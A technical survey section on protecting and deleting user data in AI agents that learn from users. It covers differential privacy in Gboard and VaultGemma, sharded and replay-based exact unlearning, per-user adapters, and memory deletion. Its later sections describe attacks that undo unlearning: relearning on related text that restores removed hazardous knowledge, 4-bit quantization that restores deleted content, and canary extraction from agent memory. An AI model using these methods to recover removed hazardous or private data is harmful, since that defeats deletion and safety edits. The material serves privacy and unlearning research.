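The language models in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, are the best-documented example of learning from users under DP. They are trained with federated learning, in which each phone trains briefly on what its user types and sends back only the change in the weights. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty models that Google trained with DP-FTRL and deployed.

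Each round of training combined clipped changes from at least 6,500 phones, with a noise multiplier σ of 7. After taking part, a phone had to wait two to six days before it could do so again. As a result, no phone contributed more than eight times to any one model, although training took 430 to 3,600 rounds. For the models that rank candidate words, ε was between 5.13 and 9.56, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy guarantee applied to each device, so it is weaker for a person with two phones.

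The private models lost almost no quality. In live tests in US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, next-word models trained with DP replaced neural networks trained without it. The share of suggestions that people picked changed by between −0.39% and +0.19%, and accuracy rose slightly in all three. In five European languages, the private models replaced older statistical models and were 8% to 12% more accurate.

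This depended on two conditions that agents can't easily meet. The models had only 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, less than a hundredth of the number in even a small agent model. Google also had between 0.8 and 16.6 million phones per language, so it could wait before training on the same phone again. European Portuguese, with the fewest phones, had the weakest privacy guarantee.

Each of these figures covers the training of one model, so none describes a loop that keeps training indefinitely. Xu and colleagues measure privacy mainly with ρ, which adds up over separate training runs. The first private model for Spanish in Spain had a ρ of 0.81 and its successor had 0.35, so someone whose phone helped train both has a total of 1.16. That total will grow with every further model the phone helps train.

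*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes DP as one of several layers of protection. Another is secure aggregation, which Google used for two of the models. This cryptographic method lets Google's server see only the sum of many phones' changes. DP alone doesn't hide individual contributions from the company that adds the noise, and an agent company that trains on logged conversations already has access to their contents.

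### What larger models lose

VaultGemma shows how much performance a general language model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is at most 2.0, with δ at 1.1 in ten billion. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 39.1%, while Google's ordinary model of the same size, Gemma 3 1B, scored 61.0%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2% and Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%. Google describes VaultGemma's overall performance as similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

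The large drop in factual knowledge is consistent with how DP works. DP training treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail, and the noise hides both. A model that has lost facts may also make up more false ones. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines this problem.

VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document spans several sequences, and each copy of a repeated document counts separately. This may be acceptable for web text, but a coding session of 100,000 tokens would span about 98 sequences. Simply multiplying an ε of 2 per sequence by 98 gives an ε of nearly 200 for the whole session.

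The guarantee also covers only the data from the training run that used DP, which is why Noor and colleagues could extract personal details from VaultGemma after fine-tuning it without DP. More commonly, a company adds DP only when it fine-tunes a public model. This protects its users' data, but whatever the base model had already memorized stays in the weights.

DP reduces quality less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because a pretrained model has already learned the language. The size of the reduction depends on how much the model still has to learn. Chua and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights, using DP to protect all the text from any one email sender or about any one book. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each token, so lower is better. On the Enron emails, perplexity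 was 18.6 without DP, 28.3 with weak privacy (ε = 8) and 33.4 with strong privacy (ε = 1). On summaries of books, it was 24.1, 27.0 and 27.3. In both cases, adding DP at ε = 8 raised perplexity more than tightening it to ε = 1 did.

Charles and colleagues found that private fine-tuning beat the untuned model at every ε they tested, from 1 upwards. For Stack Overflow, δ was about one in a billion. Their second dataset, of news articles, treated each website as a user and had only 8,759 of them. They calculated ε as if there had been ten times as many, so the news result is a projection for a larger service.

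More computing power will not close these gaps by itself. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) found that extra computation sometimes brings almost no improvement unless the developer also accepts a larger ε or collects more data. Choosing the right model size, batch size and number of steps cut the computation needed for similar quality and privacy by a factor of 5 to 100. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) used a second program to adjust the clipping and noise during training. Their method reached the final quality of other methods with 13% to 43% as many updates, at the same ε and δ.

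### Private learning from feedback

Most of this evidence concerns models that learn to predict text, while Cursor's agents learn from rewards. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) presents a DP method for reinforcement learning and tests it on two tasks, writing positive reviews and writing summaries that people prefer. It reports competitive quality under strong privacy guarantees, but neither task resembles updating a model for months on data from the same users.

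In principle, user-level clipping suits a training loop like Cursor's. The user's code, the agent's suggestion and the reward all enter the weights through one gradient, so limiting that gradient covers all three. Cursor already uses large batches, which reduce the effect of DP's noise on training. However, Cursor's gains per version are small, and the added noise could easily erase them.

### What the guarantee leaves out

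DP protects what one unit, here a user, contributes, so it does little for a secret that many users share. If 200 employees paste the same server address into their sessions, removing any one employee's data hardly changes what the model learns. For the group as a whole, ε is up to 200 times as large. A company could make each customer organisation the unit instead, but it would then have far fewer units, which makes each one harder to hide.

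DP also permits harm from conclusions that are correct in general. Suppose a model learns from thousands of sessions that people with a certain job title and set of tools usually work on weapons systems. It can then infer that an engineer who fits this description probably does too, even if she never used the service. The harm does not come from her data, so DP does not prevent it.

For the same reason, DP does not stop a model from producing text that was likely anyway. In their study of commercial interfaces, Liu and colleagues prove that a small ε gives no useful upper bound on the probability of producing a given text. Even the strictest guarantee would not stop a model from generating an email address by combining common names.

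Differentially private training also doesn't protect anything outside the weights. The company still has its logs, and an agent can still repeat whatever is in its context or external memory.

### Large epsilons and the audits that test them

An ε of 8 allows an outcome to be almost 3,000 times as likely with a person's data as without it, which critics can fairly call a weak guarantee. Defenders reply that the definition assumes an extremely well-informed attacker, who may know every record except one and have seen every step of training, and that models trained with a large ε still resist the attacks researchers have tried.

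Part of this reply is simple arithmetic. Liu and colleagues cite a bound for an attacker who would guess a secret correctly with probability p₀ without the model:

chance of a correct guess ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

For a random four-digit door code, p₀ is 1 in 10,000. One guess succeeds less than 0.1% of the time at ε = 2, but could succeed up to 23% of the time at ε = 8, which is no real protection. For a random nine-digit number, one guess at ε = 8 succeeds at most about 1 time in 335,000. A large ε can therefore guarantee that a long access key is safe, provided that the unit of privacy covers every copy of the key, but it guarantees little for a short code.

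The rest of the reply depends on experiments. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes tests on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on restaurant and shop reviews. The model trained without DP reproduced planted canaries 80% of the time, while the private version did not reproduce them, and the largest private model was almost as useful as the ordinary one. Xu and colleagues recount that Google trained keyboard models with clipping and noise, and checked them with canaries, before Gboard had a formal ε. VaultGemma's developers prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, and it never produced the next 50, even approximately. All the earlier Gemma models showed some memorization in this test. However, VaultGemma's ε is only 2, so its result is weak evidence about large epsilons.

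Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails at several values of ε. DP reduced extraction, but lowering ε further helped only modestly, especially for strings of ten tokens. This result can support either the view that a large ε already provides most of the benefit or the criticism that ε is a poor measure of the risk people care about.

An audit tests the guarantee with the attacks from earlier sections. If training satisfies (ε, δ), no membership inference attack can exceed

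share of training records identified ≤ e^ε × share of other records wrongly flagged + δ

The attack by Ilić and colleagues identified 66.3% of an ordinary GPT-2 model's training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. Training with an ε below about 4.2 would have ruled out this result, since e^ε limits the ratio of the two rates and e^4.2 is about 66. If a company claims an ε of 2 per text and an auditor gets such a result, the calculation or the code contains an error.

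An audit proves much less when its attack finds few training texts. If the best attack on a model with a stated ε of 8 finds 2% of the training texts at the same error rate, the audit shows only that the true ε is at least 0.7. The true ε could be close to 0.7, or a better attack could later show that it is higher. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) criticizes an earlier audit for testing only one ε and too few fine-tuning methods, and says it is still unclear how well differential privacy protects language models in practice.

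Tools for such audits are becoming easier to obtain. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's software for private fine-tuning and auditing. To test a user-level guarantee for an agent that keeps learning, an auditor would have to invent users, spread each one's canaries over months of sessions, and give the attack every checkpoint released in that time. An audit that plants one message and examines one checkpoint tests a much weaker guarantee.

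## Deleting user data by keeping it separable

Differential privacy limits what a user's data leaves in the weights but never reduces it to zero. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that reaching zero would require an ε of 0, at which the model could learn nothing. A user who asks for deletion wants that remainder removed too. A company can do this if it keeps each user's contribution in a separate part of the system from the start, because it can then delete or rebuild only that part.

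### What exact unlearning requires

Because training involves chance, Bourtoule and colleagues define deletion by comparing probabilities. Let D be the training data without a user's records and D′ the data with them, A the training method and U the deletion method. U achieves exact unlearning if

Pr[U(A(D′)) in S] = Pr[A(D) in S]

for every set S of possible weights. This resembles differential privacy with ε and δ at zero, except that the two sides have to match only after the deletion. Retraining from scratch on D meets the definition automatically, and any cheaper method has to produce the same result.

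The same weights could come from training with or without the deleted data, so nobody can prove a deletion by inspecting the finished model. The evidence has to come from the procedure, and Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that companies release their code for regulators to audit. Exact unlearning also doesn't stop someone who kept the earlier model from comparing it with the new one. Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, therefore treat deletion as data maintenance and add differential privacy as a separate requirement. Their methods meet both requirements for simple statistics and clustering, but the paper offers no such method for neural networks.

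### Shards and slices

Bourtoule and colleagues propose SISA training, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The company splits its data into shards, with each record in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange gradients. To answer a question, the company combines the models' predictions by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. When a user asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model whose shard held the record. With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes a twentieth of the computation of full retraining.

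Slicing reduces retraining a little further. Within each shard, training adds the data in stages and saves a checkpoint before each stage, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint saved before the deleted record was added. For a single request, this cuts the remaining work by at most a third on average, because the later stages take the longest, as they repeat all the earlier data.

The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. If K requests fall on S shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

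S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

With 20 shards and 30 requests, the average number of shards the company retrains is 20 × (1 − 0.95³⁰), or about 15.7, which is almost four fifths of the system. In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests, the advantage of sharding disappeared once requests outnumbered shards by more than three to one.

More shards would help, but each model would learn from less data. On simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. For a dataset of shopping records, using 20 shards with 50 slices each made eight deletions 4.6 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories, the same setup was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 deletions and lost 19 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the loss, and an image classifier built this way with ten shards lost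 about four points. This case is more relevant to agent companies because they also start from pretrained models.

A company would have to assign data to shards by user, however. If it distributes sessions at random, a user with 100 sessions will have data in nearly all 20 shards, and the company will have to retrain all of those shards to fulfill one deletion request. It could also put users who seem likely to request deletion in the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this with users from three countries and lost 1.3 points of accuracy compared with random shards. They warn that people whom a model treats unfairly may be especially likely to want their data deleted, and that grouping them could make the model less fair.

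For a language model, averaging the shards' probabilities means running all 20 models for every token. *FIT to Forget* (2026) says exact methods such as SISA require too much computation to be practical for modern language models. Smaller separable parts require less. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) lists two designs that use them: S3T, which divides the data among small trainable components, and LMEraser, which divides private data among separately trained prompts.

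### Replaying a chain of updates

SISA works because the shards never influence one another. But when a company keeps updating one model, each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. To remove a user's data exactly, the company has to return to the last checkpoint before it first used that data and redo every later update without it. If that checkpoint is 30 days old and the company updates the model every five hours, it has to redo about 144 updates.

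If redoing one update takes an hour, redoing all 144 takes six days. During that time the company releases new versions built on the old weights, and it has to redo those too. It catches up after 180 updates, or seven and a half days. By then, more users will probably have asked for deletion.

Abdullah X tested whether such a replay can be exact. During training, a log recorded the random seed, the learning rate and which examples went into each small batch. After a deletion request, the program restored a checkpoint from before the deleted examples were first used and repeated the training from there. It replaced each deleted example with a dummy that had no effect on the weights, so that the others kept their places. On models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run without the deleted examples.

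The log took little space, about 4 megabytes for the largest model, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But replaying the training without a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original 3,183. These tests used a single GPU, and repeating training exactly is harder across many machines.

The amount of training the company has to repeat depends on how early the first deleted example appears in the run. If m deleted examples lie at random points, the company has to repeat about m / (m + 1) of the run on average, even if it saved a checkpoint just before the first one.

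| Random deletion requests | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a chain to replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 91% |
| 30 | 15.7 | 97% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 98% |

If someone changes their mind a day after contributing data, removing it from the chain requires only a short replay, because the data entered late. Removing all of a regular user's data requires replaying the chain from the day they joined.

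### Later data that depend on the deleted data

Even a perfect replay can fail to remove what the model learned from a user, because the agent may already have repeated it in other users' sessions. Suppose the model learns an unusual function name from Anna's sessions and suggests it to Ben, who accepts it. Ben's session now contains the name, and the next update rewards the model for suggesting it. If Anna asks for deletion, the company can remove her sessions and replay the rest, but the model will learn the name again from Ben's.

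To remove Anna's influence completely, the company would need to know how Ben would have reacted to a suggestion he never saw. The policy gradient formula also requires suggestions from the current weights, but the logged ones came from weights that had learned from Anna. These problems are inferred from how the training loop works, not measured. The effect of one ordinary user is probably small, but a large customer whose code shaped many later suggestions could have a larger effect.

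Existing theory mostly assumes that the deleted information did not affect the user's later inputs. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies deletion from an agent's running session rather than from its weights. It proves that if unwanted information enters at step τ of a session with T steps, exact removal can require redoing all T − τ + 1 steps from τ onward. The replay reuses the user's later messages, which assumes they would have been the same without that information.

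*Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) also assumes that the whole stream of data is fixed in advance. Its method avoids replay by adding noise to the weights when someone requests deletion. Under some conditions, later updates shrink the difference that one record made, so older records need less noise. The proof requires a convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a single bowl), and a neural network's loss isn't convex. In the Enron experiments, some addresses became extractable only after later training, so a company can't assume that a record's influence in a language model fades steadily.

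A company that promises exact deletion therefore has to say which alternative history it means. It can reproduce training on its logs without Anna's sessions, but it can't reproduce what would have happened if she had never used the service. Even training without her sessions needs a precise definition, because the replay gave different weights when Abdullah X removed the examples and closed the gaps in the batches instead of filling them with dummy examples.

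Training order also limits approximate deletion methods that need less compute. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied approximate methods that use only the data to be deleted. The models behaved differently afterwards, so no such method could have made all of them match a single retrained model.

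### One adapter per user

Deletion is much simpler if a user's data never enter the shared weights. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a design from Microsoft AI with three layers. The first is a base model that stays frozen. The second is a set of four shared adapters, for security, code, data and general questions, which are trained on curated datasets that contain no user data. The third is a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes for each user, which holds a small personal adapter, settings that favour certain shared adapters, and vectors that adjust the model's internal signals towards the user's preferred style. The company can delete a user's data by deleting that folder.

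Schneider and colleagues tested the design on two small models by comparing answers generated without the folder to stored answers from the model before personalization. The differences stayed within the expected range of random variation in 82% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini and 89% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both sets of answers came from the same weights, so the failures don't mean that user data survived, and a somewhat wider range raised the pass rates to 97% and 99%. The test mostly measures random variation and would not detect a forgotten backup of the folder, so the case for deletion depends on the design rather than on these results.

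The evidence for useful personalization is weaker. The experiment used four synthetic users, each with a different specialty, and measured style by counting keywords. Real users' interests overlap more, and they want more than a change of tone. The folder is also a convenient target for theft because it collects what the system has learned about one person. When the company replaces the base model, it must retrain every personal adapter, so it has to either keep the users' data or start over with new data.

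The main drawback is that users no longer benefit from one another's corrections. If a thousand developers correct the same mistake, the company ends up with a thousand corrected adapters, and the next new user still encounters the mistake. Schneider and colleagues suggest updating the shared adapters with differential privacy, but they haven't tested this, and it would again leave a small, permanent contribution from each user in the shared adapters.

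An adapter for a whole organisation lets colleagues learn from one another. The company deletes the adapter, a single file, when the customer leaves, but if one employee asks for deletion, it has to retrain the adapter on everyone else's data.

The same applies to a user who wants to delete one fact and keep the rest. Dennis and colleagues trained a fresh adapter on the facts from all conversations so far, so their system could drop a fact from the list and train again. One training run took about 1.5 hours on a data-centre processor or 8.2 hours on a consumer graphics card. But the system extracts facts in three overlapping passes, and each fact ends up in 40 to 60 practice conversations on average, so deleting a fact would require finding every version of it. Dennis and colleagues didn't test such a deletion. They estimate that the full nightly process costs about $5 per user in the cloud,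 or $5 million a night for a million users. It can also run on the user's own computer, where the user can delete the adapter without relying on the company.

Companies may want to merge separate adapters later to save storage and computing time. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merging or further training can restore influence that an earlier deletion removed. Restricting updates to a small part of the shared weights doesn't solve the problem either, because if many users' data change the same few weights, their contributions are as hard to separate as before.

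### Updates that a company can subtract

For one simple kind of learning, deletion is exact even though everyone's data are mixed. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) keeps a large model frozen and trains only a final layer by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. Let X be the table of signals that the frozen model produces for all records, y the correct answers and λ the strength of the penalty. The best weights are

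w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Both XᵀX and Xᵀy are sums with one term per record. To delete a record, the program subtracts its terms and recalculates w. The order of the records makes no difference, so there is no chain to replay. In a test with 200 deletions in a row, the method needed one exchange between a user's device and the server for each, and no saved checkpoints. It was orders of magnitude faster than the retraining methods it was compared with.

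Such a layer can classify or score things, but it can't change how the frozen model writes. A coding product could perhaps use one to decide whether to show a suggestion, and keep what it learns from users out of the model that writes the suggestions.

### Deletion in external memory

Agents with external memory make copies of what users tell them, so deleting one record may not be enough. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted canaries such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in 500 simulated chat histories and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. The attacks on Gemma 3 12B recovered 73% of the canaries when the memory held the user's original messages, but 29% when it held only key facts that a model had extracted from those messages. With only the extracted facts, the agent still answered 52% of ordinary questions about the user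 correctly, down from 57%.

Much of this protection depends on the kind of secret. A model that picks out key facts will often drop a meaningless code but is more likely to keep a home address or a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues found that shorter memories lost exact strings but mostly kept facts that could be paraphrased.

The extracted facts also remain after the messages they came from are deleted. In a smaller test with 50 chat histories, Chen and colleagues deleted the original record but kept the extracted facts. The canary remained recoverable in 21% of cases on Gemma, the same as with no deletion at all. Three other methods reduced the figure to zero: rewriting the summaries from cleaned messages, removing the canary from every copy, and replacing it everywhere with a marker. These results are limited because the program knew the exact string to search for. It would not find an address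 that a summary had reworded. The test also provides no evidence about weights, since the agent's model never changed.

Information can also survive in a running session, in summaries, plans and the stored calculations that let a model continue without rereading its whole context. Yao and colleagues found that deleting the memory record did not change how much such a session leaked. Telling the agent to forget worked no better, because it always revealed the information in response to at least one of six differently worded questions. When they blacked out the original text, in 80% of episodes the agent still acted on a preference the user had withdrawn, though it never repeated the words.

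Restoring the session to the point before the information arrived and replaying the rest without it did work, and took up to nine times less computation than restarting the session. Replay is practical here because a session is short and the agent can record all of it, but replay can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

The exact methods for removing a memory record from a model's weights work only if the company prepared before training on it. Abdullah X's replay needs a complete log and a checkpoint from before the data arrived, and Schneider and colleagues say their design can't be added to a model already trained on user data. Without that preparation, the company has to retrain from scratch or try to edit the existing weights.

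## Removing data from weights that have already learned it

Editing the existing weights takes only a short round of further training, so it costs far less than retraining. Researchers call this approximate unlearning, and its aim is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the deleted data. The developer supplies a forget set, which holds the data to remove, and usually a retain set, which holds examples of what the model should still be able to do. Most methods then minimize

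forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ sets the balance between the two. The developer needs the data in order to remove it, so a company that has already erased a user's chat from its logs no longer has a forget set.

### How the main methods change the weights

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. The program adds the gradient on the forget set to the weights instead of subtracting it, so each step makes that text less probable. In ordinary training, each step raises a correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the changes shrink as the model learns it. Gradient ascent lowers the score in the same proportion, so the changes grow as p falls, and they stay near their maximum even after the model has forgotten the token. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a model treated this way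 quickly lost all its usefulness and wrote gibberish.

Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let r be the probability of the deleted text under the current weights, divided by its probability before unlearning. The forget loss is the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The resulting gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, and so is this factor. With β at 1, the factor falls to about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less probable, and the push nearly stops. NPO can still damage other abilities, because the deleted text shares words and grammar with everything else the model writes, but the damage builds up much more slowly.

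Other methods change the model's internal signals rather than its output probabilities. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). When the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes the signals in certain layers towards a random direction, so the later layers receive little usable information. A second term keeps the signals for the retain set close to their original values. RMU can also damage related skills. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. The model got 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right after RMU, compared with 80% after a method that makes its predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

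In distillation, the developer first applies one of the unlearning methods above, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to match the edited model's probabilities on ordinary text. The new model never trains on the forget set directly. However, it can lose any ability that the distillation text doesn't exercise, and distillation takes nearly as much compute as training from scratch.

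### How researchers measure forgetting

The usual standard is a model retrained without the forget set, which is feasible for small tests. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison easy by using invented data, with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. A model learns all of them by fine-tuning, then must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Forget quality measures how closely the resulting model resembles one fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, and model utility measures what it can still do. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tested was effective. Negative preference optimization (NPO) later gave reasonable results even when forgetting 50% of the data, while earlier methods struggled with 10%.

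*MUSE* (2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. One test gives the model the start of a deleted passage and compares its continuation with the original. Another uses questions that GPT-4 wrote to be answerable only from the deleted text. A third runs a membership inference attack and compares the result with that of the same attack on a retrained model. A score near zero means that the attack gives similar results on both models.

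The lowest score is not always the best. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the retrained model scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about news articles it had never seen. Partly correct guesses earn points, so a model that scores 0 has lost more than the articles. Forgetting can also overshoot on the privacy test, where the original model scored −99.8 and a model edited with NPO and a retain loss scored +107.2. The edited model gave the deleted articles suspiciously low probabilities, which an attacker could use to recognize them.

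Even a model whose answers perfectly match those of a model retrained without the data may still hold that data in its weights. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities on both languages were practically the same as those of the English-only model. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Fine-tuning had changed how the model used its knowledge of Korean but left much of that knowledge in the weights.

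Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define real removal by the information left in the weights rather than by the model's behaviour. If a model unlearns a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from those it would have had if the other year were true. This means the mutual information between the answer and the weights should be zero. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers try to recover the fact instead.

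### Relearning from related text

In a relearning attack, the attacker trains the edited model a little further and checks whether the deleted information returns. Its return is evidence that the information was still in the weights only if the new training text doesn't contain it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers used gradient ascent to remove the knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model, then fine-tuned it on general paragraphs based on public articles, which did not answer any of the test questions. GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after the extra training. When they unlearned through an adapter using negative preference optimization (NPO), the score fell from 5.92 to 1, and training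 on the public text raised it to 5.08.

A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why this works. They fine-tuned a model on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on passages that ended with "Anthony" and never included "Mark". As "Anthony" became more probable again, "Mark" became more probable after it. Unlearning had made both names less probable but had not broken the link between them. Repetition strengthened the link. The pair came back in every test when each list had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests when each had contained it three times, and in none when each had contained it once.

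A server name that a team typed in hundreds of sessions should therefore be easier to revive than a door code that somebody mentioned once. Revival also depends on the content of the new text. The model always produced the pair after training on English text that ended with "Anthony", but did so 20% of the time after training on lists of women's names and 9% after gibberish.

Related text might still help a model guess, so Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule this out. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and trained the model to unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Llama 3 8B regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong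 answers, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities.

These were facts from the model's original training, whereas user data enter an agent later, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Deeb and Roger found an exception for fine-tuned facts. They fine-tuned the model on random birth years for made-up people, applied each unlearning method and ran the same attack. Most of the accuracy came back after RMU, but it stayed below 35% after the other two methods, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse, and warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from the original training.

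For an agent that learns from its users, though, fine-tuned facts are the closer comparison, so this is the most encouraging result for deletion in these experiments. But it comes from one dataset, and Hu and colleagues also used fine-tuned data in their tests on names, TOFU and Harry Potter, where the data returned. In one of those tests, the attack recovered more than 70% of the missing keywords after light unlearning and fewer after heavier unlearning. A detail that has passed through months of updates may also behave more like original training data than like a fact from one brief round of fine-tuning.

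Newer methods score better on the benchmarks but have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (August 2026) presents a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined TOFU measure, compared with 0.64 for NPO. The method and its closest rival both lost ground after one more training pass over the forget set. That pass trains the model on the deleted answers, so part of the loss is ordinary learning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) attacked 11 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version edited with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions, and a later variant regained 30. Some versions regained little, but unlearning had either barely changed them or ruined their general behaviour.

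### Rounding the weights can undo the edit

Companies often quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits, to make them cheaper to run. This can erase small changes made by unlearning. If the largest weight in a block is 200, 4-bit storage allows only multiples of 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, both values are stored as 0 and the change is lost. With 8 bits, the steps are about 1.6, small enough to preserve the change.

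Unlearning mostly makes small changes like these. To protect a model's other abilities, developers use learning rates such as 0.00001, about a thirtieth of the rate in Llama 3 8B's original training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues edited models with several methods that include a retain loss. The models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

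The scores below are for the news articles. Higher means more knowledge.

| Model | Deleted articles | Deleted articles, 4-bit | Other articles | Other articles, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the deleted articles | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
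| NPO | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| NPO with retain loss | 46.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

Forgetting produced by gradient ascent alone survives rounding of the weights only because gradient ascent has destroyed the model. With a retain loss, rounding restored knowledge of both the deleted articles and the other articles, which fits the explanation that rounding undid the edit and the damage together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to stop rounding from restoring deleted knowledge by using a higher learning rate only on the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. In one test on the Harry Potter books, knowledge of the deleted text after rounding fell from 33.7 to 4.8, but the same model's score on a truthfulness test, before any rounding, fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

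Heavier unlearning can resist rounding and still leave the data recoverable. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model whose score dropped from 78.9 to 0 after gradient ascent. Rounding to 4 bits, clever prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) failed to restore the knowledge, but further training returned the score to 78.2. A company therefore has to test the compressed version its customers use, and even then a good result applies only to the attacks included in the test.

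### Attempts to make removal last

Lee and colleagues offer the most convincing answer. In their tests on Korean and on arithmetic, a fresh model distilled from an edited one relearned the missing skill far more slowly than the edited model did, and sometimes about as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. To lower the cost, they also tried damaging the edited model instead of starting from nothing. The new starting weights are

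(1 − α) × edited weights + α × β × random noise

where β scales the noise and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Distillation then repairs the damage, until the model regains at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or runs out of training text. A larger α gave more lasting removal and needed more computation. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computation.

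The method did less well on a more realistic task. When Lee and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, their method slowed relearning, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute this to too little distillation, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. Spending 60% of a training run on one deletion request would be impractical, but a company that regularly distils a large model into a smaller one could unlearn all pending requests first and get most of the benefit with little extra compute. These experiments did not test whether this would remove one user's address as well as it removes a language.

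Defences that need less compute try to make the edit harder to reverse. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ordinary NPO leaves the weights in a narrow dip of the loss, where a small change in any of several directions undoes the forgetting. Sharpness-aware methods look for a broader dip. At each step, they find the small change to the weights that would best restore the deleted data, then train the model to keep forgetting even after that change. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness to how existing methods alter the model's internal signals. They mostly change the few directions in which these signals vary most, and relearning easily reverses those changes. A method that targets directions with less variation allowed much less recovery in tests on hazardous knowledge and historical dates.

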